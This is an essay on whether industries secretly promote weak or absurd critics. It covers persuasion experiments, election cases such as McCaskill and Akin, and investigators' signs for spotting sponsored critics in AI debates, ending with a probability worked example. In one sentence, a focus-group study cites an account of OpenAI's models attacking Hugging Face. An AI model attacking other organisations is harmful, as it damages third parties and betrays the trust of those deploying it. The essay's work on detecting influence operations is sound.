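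In Barnett and colleagues' later game with hidden sticks, weak evidence backfired only among people who expected to see a contestant's best stick. This supported the explanation that Fernbach's team had rejected. A model that accounted for each participant's expectations fitted the results best, though by a small margin. Both explanations could be right in different settings, since the contestant who showed the sticks obviously wanted to win, whereas the sentence about the tax credit had no particular source.

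Which explanation is right matters to the battery company because, if people simply forget about other causes, the man with the video channel can deliver the weak argument even if nobody thinks he is a leading critic.

Sloman suggested that a politician could undermine an opposing position by emphasizing its weakest argument. That goes a little beyond the experiments, in which the weak evidence was true and relevant. A $250 credit, for example, is a small reason to expect more electric cars, whereas a claim about dreams gives no reason to expect a fire. The participants also answered immediately and heard no strong argument, so the results apply best to someone who sees one short news item about batteries and then forgets the subject.

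### A weak argument beside a strong one

Officials deciding on the fire-safety rule would have access to the engineer's tests. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) studied how people respond to strong and weak arguments presented together. In four experiments, participants read invented posts or articles that recommended a project or a medical check-up. Some read only one strong argument, such as that a train journey would be half an hour shorter. Others read three or four weaker arguments first, such as that the route would have fewer curves, and then the strong one. The table gives their average support for each proposal on a five-point scale.

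| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | Not tested | 4.22 |
| Rebuilding a railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | Not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | Not tested |
| Annual health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Obermaier and Koch intended the extra arguments about the cultural centre to be weak, but participants rated them near the middle of the scale. The health check experiment then deliberately compared moderate arguments with clearly weak ones, and again the moderate arguments helped while the weak ones hurt.

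These experiments were small, with 36 to 62 people in each group, and Obermaier and Koch used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided test would put the railway result at roughly p = 0.08, above the usual cut-off. Other research has had mixed results. Across four studies, *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) found that health and civic organisations weakened their appeals by adding mildly good reasons to strong ones. *When Less is More*, a preprint that includes arguments about AI regulation, reports signs of the same effect in its first study but did not replicate it in the second. In a third study, a weak argument made the whole case less persuasive when it went against what the reader already thought.

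In Obermaier and Koch's experiments, a single speaker made all the arguments for each proposal. That resembles steering or planting, in which the engineer herself ends up publishing a weak claim next to her tests. The results apply less to a crank with his own channel, because people don't have to count his opinions as part of her case.

The railway experiment also suggests that an industry would gain more by keeping a strong argument from being heard than by surrounding it with weak ones. Adding weak arguments to the strong one lowered support by 0.28 points. Among participants who saw only the weak arguments, support was 2.70, another 0.77 points lower.

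### Inoculation

An industry might hope that people who have heard a weak version of a criticism will resist a strong version later. The psychologist William McGuire studied a similar idea in the early 1960s and called it inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. He gave people a weakened argument against one of their beliefs, together with a refutation, before they heard a full attack on that belief.

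McGuire chose beliefs that his students had probably never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. In an experiment he published with Demetrios Papageorgis in 1961, average agreement with such beliefs was 12.6 on a 15-point scale when nobody attacked them and 6.6 after an attack. Agreement still fell to 7.4 among students who had read arguments in favour of the belief before the attack, but only to 10.3 among those who had first read some objections and their refutations.

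John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis. People who had received an inoculating message resisted a later attack moderately better than people who had received none, by about 0.43 standard deviations. The message protected people about as well against arguments it had not mentioned as against those it had refuted.

This last result is the most useful to the battery company because it suggests that a spokesman who refutes the claim about dreams could make viewers more resistant to the engineer's tests, even if he never mentions them. The refutation is essential, however. John Doomer's posts contained none, so inoculation research gives no reason to think they protected anyone against better arguments about AI.

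Even the spokesman's case is only loosely comparable. McGuire's students already believed firmly in brushing their teeth, and inoculation helped them keep that belief. It would do less for a company whose customers have no firm opinion about battery safety or distrust its spokesman. Banas and Rains also found that the protection weakened after about two weeks. Safety rules often take more than a year to write, so the company would have to keep finding new weak criticism to refute.

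### Attacks on a distorted opponent

George Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman tested the straw man in two experiments in 2009. Participants read an exchange between politicians in which one misrepresented the other's position and then attacked the misrepresentation. The technique helped the attacker only when participants had little motivation to think carefully about the issue.

People may also notice some distortions more readily than others. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) found that readers were more willing to accept a straw man that attacked a speaker's argument than one that attacked the speaker's conclusion. If this holds for batteries, people would be more likely to accept the company's misdescription of the engineer's tests than a false claim that she wants to ban every battery in the country.

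Neither finding covers the weak man exactly, because the company's spokesman quotes the man with the video channel accurately. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well the tactic works on attentive people. But an official writing the rule has a strong motive to think about it and will probably notice that the spokesman has not mentioned the engineer.

### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

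Research on protest has produced seemingly contradictory results. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020). When protesters blocked motorways or vandalized property, participants supported their movement less, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. Even people who agreed with the protesters reacted this way. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives who read about activists blocking the entrance to an abortion clinic supported the anti-abortion movement less afterward.

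Two of the same researchers then found that radicals can help moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments in which 2,772 people read about two groups in the same movement. For some, the first group held peaceful marches. For others, it used radical tactics, such as pouring animal blood over meat delivery trucks or throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees. The description of the second, moderate group never changed.

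Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group was violent or destructive. In the climate experiment, average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points. The difference was small in both experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations. With one person picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about the radical tactics would support the moderates more only about 54% of the time.

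The two sets of results are compatible, because a riot can damage the rioters' reputation while making peaceful groups in the same movement look reasonable. The effect on their shared cause is less clear. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that support for it fell, while Simpson and colleagues found no effect on broader questions such as climate policy. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Extreme tactics reduced support for the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with 485 and 455 people. A radical group raised support for the moderates in one and lowered support for the radicals in the other.

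In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) presents data from a British national survey conducted before and after the blockade. In a 2024 article based on 1,415 respondents, Ostarek and colleagues reported that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also increased their support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The survey could not separate the blockade's effect from that of other news. A United Nations climate summit had opened the day before the blockade began, and the summit could also have made people think better of Friends of the Earth.

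This is discouraging for an industry that hopes to damage moderates by promoting radicals, but these studies concern radical critics, who are not necessarily weak ones. Someone who throws stones at an oil company may have excellent evidence about the climate. The man with the video channel has used no such tactics, but his beliefs make him a weak critic. Simpson and colleagues came closest to testing someone like him when they varied the first group's aims separately from its tactics, although they tested an extreme demand rather than an absurd claim. The demand, to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, made that group less popular but had no clear effect on support for the moderates.

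The design may also have favoured the moderates, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast easy to see. A television viewer might hear about them months apart and remember only that both opposed batteries. No opponent in the experiments tried to persuade participants that the groups were the same, as an industry using the tactic would. Simpson and colleagues expect that this could cancel the benefit to moderates, or even reverse it.

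Activists may be easy to push towards tactics that lose them support. In a pilot study for *The activist's dilemma*, 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they expected such action to win public support. A provocateur in such a group might only need to agree with the other members. But Willer pointed out that disruptive protest can draw attention to a cause and put pressure on institutions, so the provocateur's employer could face a more effective campaign.

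### Experiments and focus groups on AI

Unusually, AI had not yet divided people along party lines in early 2026. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why it had not become strongly polarizing. Without a party position to follow, people may rely more on their first impression of AI's critics than they would with an issue like climate change.

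Arguments can also become stronger when the news changes. Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI in focus groups in August 2026. In the first round, a script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to warn of future dangers, and participants saw it as conjecture or fearmongering. For the second round, the researchers replaced these references with an account of how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the attack, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them.

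Focus groups are small, and their members influence one another, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. It is still relevant to the tactic because the warnings that people dismissed came from famous and well-informed men. The script didn't include an event that had already happened. An industry that has persuaded the public to laugh at a danger can quickly lose that advantage if its product does something dangerous.

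### Todd Akin and the 2022 Republican primaries

The closest parallel outside the laboratory comes from American elections, where candidates sometimes help a weak opponent win the other party's nomination. Senator Claire McCaskill, a Democrat from Missouri, was in danger of losing her seat in 2012. Three Republicans were competing to run against her, and she thought Todd Akin, a very conservative congressman, would be the easiest to beat. She spent $1.7 million on ads attacking him as too conservative, which Republican primary voters were likely to take as a recommendation.

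McCaskill described all this herself in a 2015 article for *Politico*, so her intent is not in doubt. She wrote that she had spent more to help Akin in two weeks than he had spent on his whole primary campaign. She had also used an intermediary to tell his staff that they should put one of their advertisements back on the air.

Akin won the primary in August with 36% of the vote, against 30% and 29% for his main rivals. Twelve days later, he told a television interviewer that women rarely became pregnant from what he called "legitimate rape". McCaskill beat him in November by 55% to 39%, although Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, carried Missouri by nine points on the same day. McCaskill had chosen an opponent who was likely to say something disastrous, but some polls had put him ahead before the interview, and she might have lost if he had not said it before the election.

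Democrats used the same method in several races in 2022, usually to help candidates who denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. The table shows six of these races, with approximate spending.

| Race | Democratic spending | Boosted candidate in the primary | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois governor | $35 million | Darren Bailey won with 58% | Bailey lost, 42% to 55% |
| Pennsylvania governor | $0.8 million | Doug Mastriano won with 44% | Mastriano lost, 42% to 56% |
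| Maryland governor | $1.2 million | Dan Cox won with 52% | Cox lost, 32% to 65% |
| New Hampshire senator | $3 million | Don Bolduc won with 37% | Bolduc lost, 44% to 54% |
| Michigan's 3rd congressional district | $0.4 million | John Gibbs won with 52% | Gibbs lost, 42% to 55% |
| Colorado senator | $4 million | Ron Hanks lost with 46% | His rival, Joe O'Dea, lost, 41% to 56% |

All five boosted candidates in the table who reached the general election lost, but this may overstate how well the method works, because Democrats chose where to spend their money and preferred races they thought they could win. Maryland and Illinois vote heavily for Democrats in presidential elections. New boundaries had made Michigan's 3rd district more Democratic before Gibbs defeated Peter Meijer, the sitting Republican congressman.

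The November results prove little on their own. O'Dea, the moderate whom Democrats had tried to keep off the ballot in Colorado, lost by about 15 points, while Bolduc, the weak opponent they had wanted in New Hampshire, lost by only nine.

It is also uncertain whether the money decided the primaries. Mastriano was already leading in the polls when Democrats ran their advertisement, and Trump had endorsed several of the others. The spending could have mattered most in Michigan and New Hampshire, where the margins were about four points and one point. In New Hampshire, though, Democrats mainly attacked Bolduc's stronger rival, Chuck Morse, which is closer to a smear than to amplification.

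Better evidence that weak opponents lose votes comes from close primaries. In *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), the political scientist Andrew Hall compared US House elections in which the more extreme candidate had narrowly won the primary with those in which that candidate had narrowly lost. Since chance decides many very close contests, the two groups of districts should be similar. Nominating the extremist reduced the party's share of the general election vote by 9 to 13 percentage points. This supports McCaskill's judgement that Akin was worth having as an opponent, but it does not show that he won the nomination because of her.

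The method can also go badly wrong. In an April 2015 memo, Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign proposed building up several Republicans it considered extreme, including Donald Trump. Her staff misjudged whom she could beat, but the memo is not evidence that they caused Trump's nomination, and he hardly needed their help.

### From voters to officials

A primary removes the losing candidates, so once Gibbs had won, Michigan's voters could no longer choose Meijer. The battery company cannot remove the engineer this way, because the official can ignore the man with the video channel and telephone her instead. Elections are therefore most informative about situations in which only one critic can appear. If a legislative committee has room for one opponent of the industry at a hearing, and a senator friendly to the industry gives the seat to the man with the video channel, the engineer is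 out of the hearing just as Meijer was out of the race. She can still send the committee her tests, but they may go unread.

The participants in Obermaier and Koch's studies also read about projects that did not affect them. An official who approves an unsafe battery may have to explain the fire, so she should be harder to distract. The tactic could still influence her through the politicians who appoint her and set her budget, since they may know about the dispute only from television. A study of the tactic's effect would therefore need to look at what those politicians do as well.

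Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, propose separating public opinion from public policy, and the movement from its demands. The public could come to despise battery campaigners and still want the fire-safety rule. The official could drop the rule even though she respects the engineer, because a senator has told her that voters think the subject is a joke. A poll measuring only whether people liked the campaigners would miss both outcomes.

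## Signs that would reveal the tactic in AI debates

In the cases so far, the best evidence usually came from a lawsuit, a leak or someone who had taken part, and seldom from studying the suspected critic.

| Case | Form | Best evidence | How it came to light | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris, 1990s | Steering some critics towards harmless demands, portraying others as extremists | Internal documents | State lawsuits | One youth organisation divided; smoking bans came anyway |
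| U.S. Surgical, 1988 | Provocation | Accounts of its contractor's role; its own role unproven | Revelations soon after the arrest | Bad publicity for activists, then years of lawsuits |
| McDonald's, from 1989 | Surveillance by agents who also handed out leaflets | Sworn testimony | Libel trial | A much larger audience for the leaflet |
| PG&E, 2010 | Infiltration to argue with critics | Regulator's report | An email showing a real name | A resignation and a $390,000 payment |
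| Team Themis, 2010 | Planting, proposed only | Contractors' slides and emails | Hackers | Apparently never carried out |
| Paul Bennewitz, 1980s | Planting | Two participants' conflicting admissions | A participant's speech | A discredited witness and lasting UFO stories |
| *Dateline*, 1992 | None; the critics' own mistake | GM's investigation | A journalist's tip | NBC apologised; the regulator carried on |
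| McCaskill and Akin, 2012 | Boosting a weak opponent | McCaskill's own article | The same article | Akin won the primary and lost the election |
| Meta and TikTok, 2022 | Promoting a false charge against a rival | Internal emails | Newspaper report | Unclear, because the rumour was already spreading |
| Whales and wind farms, 2023 | Promoting a weak charge against a rival technology | An organiser's remarks; the fossil-fuel industry's role circumstantial | A reporter at a conference | Nearly half of New Jersey's residents believed it |
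| AI extinction warnings, from 2023 | Steering, alleged | Inference from benefit | Public statements | No clear loss of concern about present harms |
| John Doomer, 2026 | Invented critic | A payment the group reportedly admitted | Journalists' investigation | Embarrassment for the super PAC's network |

Most of the companies hired contractors to do the work, which lets a client say it did not know, as Leading the Future did about the AI-generated news site. But contractors have to describe their work to sell and organise it. The plan to forge a document for the Chamber of Commerce's critics is on record because three firms described it when seeking a contract, and Targeted Victory wrote its emails because it had to tell dozens of partners what to promote.

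The cases differ in other ways. Fran Trutt and Paul Bennewitz were sincere, while John Doomer apparently did not exist. Meta's consultants spread charges they wanted people to believe, while Philip Morris wanted people to recoil from "the antis".

The table also leaves out every operation that stayed secret, so signs drawn from it will work best against people who are careless, talk openly about what they do or end up in court. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. It examines 43 disputes over AI systems and sorts the responses of companies and public bodies into six kinds, including denying harm and claiming trade secrecy. Promoting weak critics is not one of the six, but the study relied on public sources and would have missed anything an organisation kept hidden.

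### Six signs, from strongest to weakest

A sign is strong if it rarely appears around critics who have had no help from an industry. By that standard, a payment or contract from the industry is the best evidence, but it can still be innocent. Advertising networks place ads automatically, so the battery company could have paid the man with the video channel before anyone there had heard of him. AI companies also pay outside critics to look for faults in their models. A contract specifying what the critic had to say, or an email giving the company's reasons for picking him, would rule out these explanations.

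Election filings are a good place to look for payments. Koltai used them to show that $40 million of the roughly $52 million Leading the Future had spent went to two other super PACs, one aimed at Democratic voters and one at Republicans. But filings usually name only the firms a committee pays, not the subcontractors those firms hire.

Nonprofits disclose less. Their tax returns name only the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, so a vendor who charged $20,000 for some comic accounts would not appear. If Build American AI reports by calendar year and gets the usual extension, its return for 2026 will be due in November 2027, a year after the midterms. Limited disclosure also hides the sources of the $24.3 million that Public First Action, on the safety side, has given to three super PACs.

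Lobbyists for foreign governments have to disclose more than domestic ones. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* notes that Hanover, a registered foreign agent, must file papers on its broad goals and funding. An American company that hires an American firm to run sockpuppets files nothing comparable.

An internal assessment that contradicts a company's public emphasis is nearly as strong evidence as a payment. Suppose the battery company's own staff conclude that the engineer's tests are right, and the press office issues statements about dreams that same week. That could be innocent if reporters asked only about dreams or the press office never saw the assessment. Emails between the two departments would settle whether the emphasis was deliberate. Outsiders usually get such emails from a whistleblower or through court discovery, in which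 each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery requires a lawsuit, and the other side will resist. Pi and colleagues describe how the insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit discovery about one of its algorithms, and how Idaho claimed that a formula for public health-care budgets was a trade secret.

Accounts that pose as strangers may share an operator, a device or a template. The most suspicious case would be two accounts posting from the same phone, one making ridiculous criticisms of AI and the other praising it keenly. Sharing can also be innocent, because colleagues use the same internet connection and campaigns give supporters text to copy. Two residents who ask the same chatbot to write an objection to a data centre may submit nearly identical letters.

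Platforms hold the records that would help most. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta explains that they can see login patterns, devices and internet addresses, though they can't always determine from these who is running a network or why. Twitter used to give outside researchers data on the networks it removed. In 2022, DiResta's team at Stanford and another research group studied six networks that targeted the midterms, and found that 84% of their 705,864 tweets received no likes. Researchers can therefore use such data to test a campaign's reach as well as its origin. X released much less about the suspected Chinese accounts it announced in August 2026.

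If mainly opponents promote a critic, that is some reason for suspicion, but people also share absurd posts because they enjoy them. The earliest shares are more informative than the total, since anyone may mock a critic who is already famous. If trade association staff were sharing a critic's clips when he had 40 followers, it would be reasonable to ask how they found him.

Paid promotion may appear in the advertising libraries that Google and Meta publish. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* used these libraries to examine Build American AI's claim to have signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. The group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements that collected people's details, or about a dollar a name. The same search would show whether an industry group had paid to promote a crank's video to voters. It would not show a private payment to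 an influencer, whose post looks like any other unless he discloses the payment. Texas adopted a rule in 2024 that requires disclosure of paid political posts, after influencers were recruited to defend the state's attorney general.

Rebuttals that name fringe figures and ignore published experts are a sign that a company is choosing weak critics to answer. An outsider can check by listing everyone who testified on a bill and noting which of them the company answered. The company may have an innocent reason for the imbalance, since a reply to an engineer's tests takes months and may appear in a technical filing that no journalist reads. The outsider also has to confirm that the experts are real and agreed to take part. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, describes a Russia-linked institute that listed genuine experts who had never agreed to take part.

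In the AI dispute, this sign has sometimes been evidence against the tactic. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* reports that Nathan Leamer, director of Build American AI, seems to spend part of his time on Twitter portraying influential AI critics in a negative light. That is closer to smearing than to picking weak opponents.

Posting that coincides with a bill or hearing is the weakest of the six signs, because sincere people also have a reason to speak then. Investigators can compare the timing with the account's whole history and with what unconnected people posted that week. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, found that a network of fake profiles had partly synchronised its posts with Israel's military campaign in Iran. It reviewed other explanations before concluding that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, was most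 likely responsible.

### The Nvidia investigations

In 2026, Model Republic used several of these signs to examine messages that favoured Nvidia. The campaigns it described promoted an industry rather than its weak critics, but an investigator would use much the same methods to find out who was behind a suspicious critic.

Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* is about the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would have let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. On 15 January, the day after President Trump approved sales of one such chip, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the bill. Some blamed it on Democrats, although its sponsor and all its cosponsors were Republicans. Two of the posts had a lowercase L in place of the "I" in "AI".

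The typo suggests that both influencers copied the same text, or that one copied the other, since the posts appeared three hours apart. It does not show who wrote the text or whether anyone paid for the posts. Model Republic also counted accounts that used the same phrases, including eight that mentioned winning or losing the "AI race", but it did not compare them with what other conservatives were writing about the bill. It conceded that a close-knit group might have shared talking points without being paid. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that strong emotion and shared identity often lead people to post similar messages without coordinating.

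According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, told the influencers that they had "copied NVIDIA talking points" so closely that they had all made the same spelling error. But Model Republic had found the error in only two posts, and nobody had shown that Nvidia wrote the text.

In February, five accounts posted seven similar attacks on a Florida bill to regulate large data centres. Johnston, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, reported that the attacks stopped the night before a committee hearing. Johnston also noted that this burst and the January one both lasted 27 hours, but that means little because each simply ran from one day into the next. The accounts' history is more useful. Four of them had promoted a film marketed by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers, and one person who had attacked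 the OVERWATCH Act was a recruiter for the firm. Johnston still called this "not a smoking gun", because influencers may work for several firms or join in without pay. The committee approved the bill by 24 votes to 1.

By November, Model Republic had better evidence than similar wording. Philip Dowdell, who wrote its investigation of more than 80 influencers, followed the links they posted. The links took readers to the article through a tracking address, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts that used this address, most of them unrelated to AI. Many of the links ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. According to the terms in an archived copy of its software from December 2023, the firm paid influencers for clicks and other responses.

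These links are much stronger evidence than a shared phrase, because someone has to issue each influencer a personal tracking code, whereas people can copy a phrase from one another. The links do not prove that every influencer was paid, and the contract terms predate most of the posts. The links also identify the contractor more clearly than its clients. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. They would deserve the closest look in an investigation of weak criticism, because an industry client could have paid to promote a poor argument for caution. But Urban Legend's clients sometimes had opposing goals, and a simpler explanation is that the client agreed with the articles.

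The more than 400 fake accounts that Model Republic found defending Jensen Huang left other traces. X listed about 80% as American but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong, which suggests their operators were disguising their connections. One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. In November, the *Financial Times* reported that US intelligence believed Huang had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of the accounts dismissed the story, and six used nearly the same words about which Nvidia chips were not going to China.

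*Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Huang admitted an affair that weekend, but it does not establish that the woman was a spy. Huang has since left Nvidia. *There's a Burgeoning 'Stand With Jensen' Movement* (Pearl, 2026) describes an open letter demanding his return, signed by Elon Musk and several other technology executives, so an investigator cannot treat support for Huang as a sign of a fake account.

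Nobody has shown who paid for the network. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. The accounts also backed the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, so they probably belong to a contractor with several clients. Nvidia would benefit from posts against export limits, but so would its investors and the Chinese companies that want its chips. The network most often attacked a strong critic, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official and a leading advocate of the limits.

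### What AI-written personas hide

Identical wording used to be one of the easiest signs to check. *PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, describes about 400 accounts on X whose operator had a language model write many versions of each message, which made the messages harder to match. Alethea still found many mistakes. The operator created many accounts on the same dates and gave some of them the same photograph. The accounts posted mostly on weekdays between nine and six, and one posted what appeared to be a chatbot's apology for being unable to complete a request. Alethea never identified the operator.

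A more careful operator could avoid most of these errors. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that fake accounts already vary the intervals between posts and imitate the language of the communities they join. People correctly tell AI-written text from human writing only 50 to 52% of the time, according to research cited in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), and detection software is unreliable on short posts. Russian operators had ChatGPT remove clues to their native language, according to Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*.

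A fake weak critic is even harder to recognise, because its mistakes fit the persona. In Alethea's network, some accounts praised the attorney general and later accused her of a cover-up. That inconsistency is odd in a loyal supporter of the president, but readers are less likely to expect consistency from a critic who believes batteries control his dreams. An operator could leave such errors in to make the critic more convincing.

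Using AI can also create new evidence. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) recounts that the people behind the "Data Center Bandwagon" posts asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed some of their security precautions. OpenAI could read those requests because they passed through its service, but operators who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no such record with a provider. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found groups in China, Iran and Israel using open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous accounts. As wording and behaviour become less informative, investigators will have to rely more on payments, tracking links and people who talk.

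### Why one sign is seldom enough

Suppose that an industry has secretly created or promoted 1% of the weak critics in a debate, and that a certain sign appears around 60% of those critics and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 weak critics, 100 have the industry's help and 60 of them show the sign. The other 9,900 have no such help, but 495 of them show it too. Someone who finds the sign has therefore found one of 555 critics, of whom 60 are industry-backed:

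P(backed | sign) = 60 / (60 + 495) = 0.11

If 1% of weak critics have industry backing and the sign is 12 times as common among them as among the rest, a critic who shows it is still about eight times as likely to have no backing as to have it. In the dispute over data centres, the true share may be far below 1%. A YouGov survey reported by Axios found that 47% of Americans thought building new ones was bad for the country, so there will be many sincere weak critics even if few of these people say anything foolish. If the share is 0.1%, the same sign would raise the probability of industry backing to only 1.2%.

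A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 11% to 59%, but only if it were independent of the first, and signs often are not independent. Sincere members of one group chat may use the same phrases and post on the same evening, so an investigator who treats wording and timing as separate evidence is partly counting the group chat twice. If the second sign appears in around 80% of the backed critics who show the first and 50% of the unaided critics who do, the probability rises only to 16%.

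A sign can be useful even if most backed critics don't show it. If investigators could find an industry contract for only 5% of backed critics, but an innocent one turned up for just one unaided critic in 100,000, finding a contract would raise the probability that a critic is backed from 1% to 98%. Failing to find one would barely lower it, since investigators would also find none for 95% of backed critics. This is why payments rank above timing, even though far more backed critics may show a timing match.

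### An invented account, step by step

An account called Socket Sally appears on X six weeks before a state committee is due to discuss a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous failures. Sally says she is a retired school nurse. She believes AI models listen to children through wall sockets and wants the bill to ban sockets in schools. The numbers below are invented, and the calculation treats the signs as independent.

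The critic's beliefs are not evidence that the industry is behind her, because the starting probability of 1% is already the figure for weak critics. Her timing is slight evidence. If 60% of backed critics and 30% of the others first appear in the weeks before a hearing, the fact that she did too doubles the probability to 2%.

A reporter looks at Sally's first 50 reposts and finds that 40 came from people who regularly defend AI companies. Suppose this is true of 60% of backed critics and 15% of the others, many of whom are just funny. The probability that Sally is backed rises to about 7%. The reporter could reasonably ask her who she is, but an article calling her a fake would probably be wrong, and it would then force a sincere woman to prove that she exists.

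The week before the hearing, a trade association issues two press releases about wall sockets. Neither mentions the two professors who have published research on AI failures and are due to testify. The association is answering a weak critic, whoever runs her account, and ignoring strong ones. This is little evidence of whether it created or promoted her, since it might have chosen such an easy target either way, so the probability that it did stays at 7%.

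Next, the reporter notices that Sally's links pass through a tracking address, with a code for her account. Four accounts that praise AI companies use the same address with other codes. If 40% of backed critics and 1% of other critics share a tracking address with such accounts, the probability that Sally is backed rises to 76%. She could still be independent, because the tracking firm may sell its services to anyone, including people who sincerely fear sockets.

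The reporter calls the school where Sally says she worked. Sally is a real person, and the local newspaper has printed her letters about sockets for nine years. In the spring, a marketing agency offered her $200 a video, and she thought its owner was an admirer. Anyone who had called her a sockpuppet would have been wrong, but the industry may still be promoting her.

Meta's advertising library shows that the trade association has spent $30,000 showing her videos in the districts of six committee members. That is a traced payment for promoting a weak critic, although the association did not invent her and she believed what she said. The association replies that the agency chose the videos and that the contract has ended. The written instructions the agency received would show whether it chose them, but they will not appear in an advertising library, and the association's tax return may only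 give the agency's name and fee.
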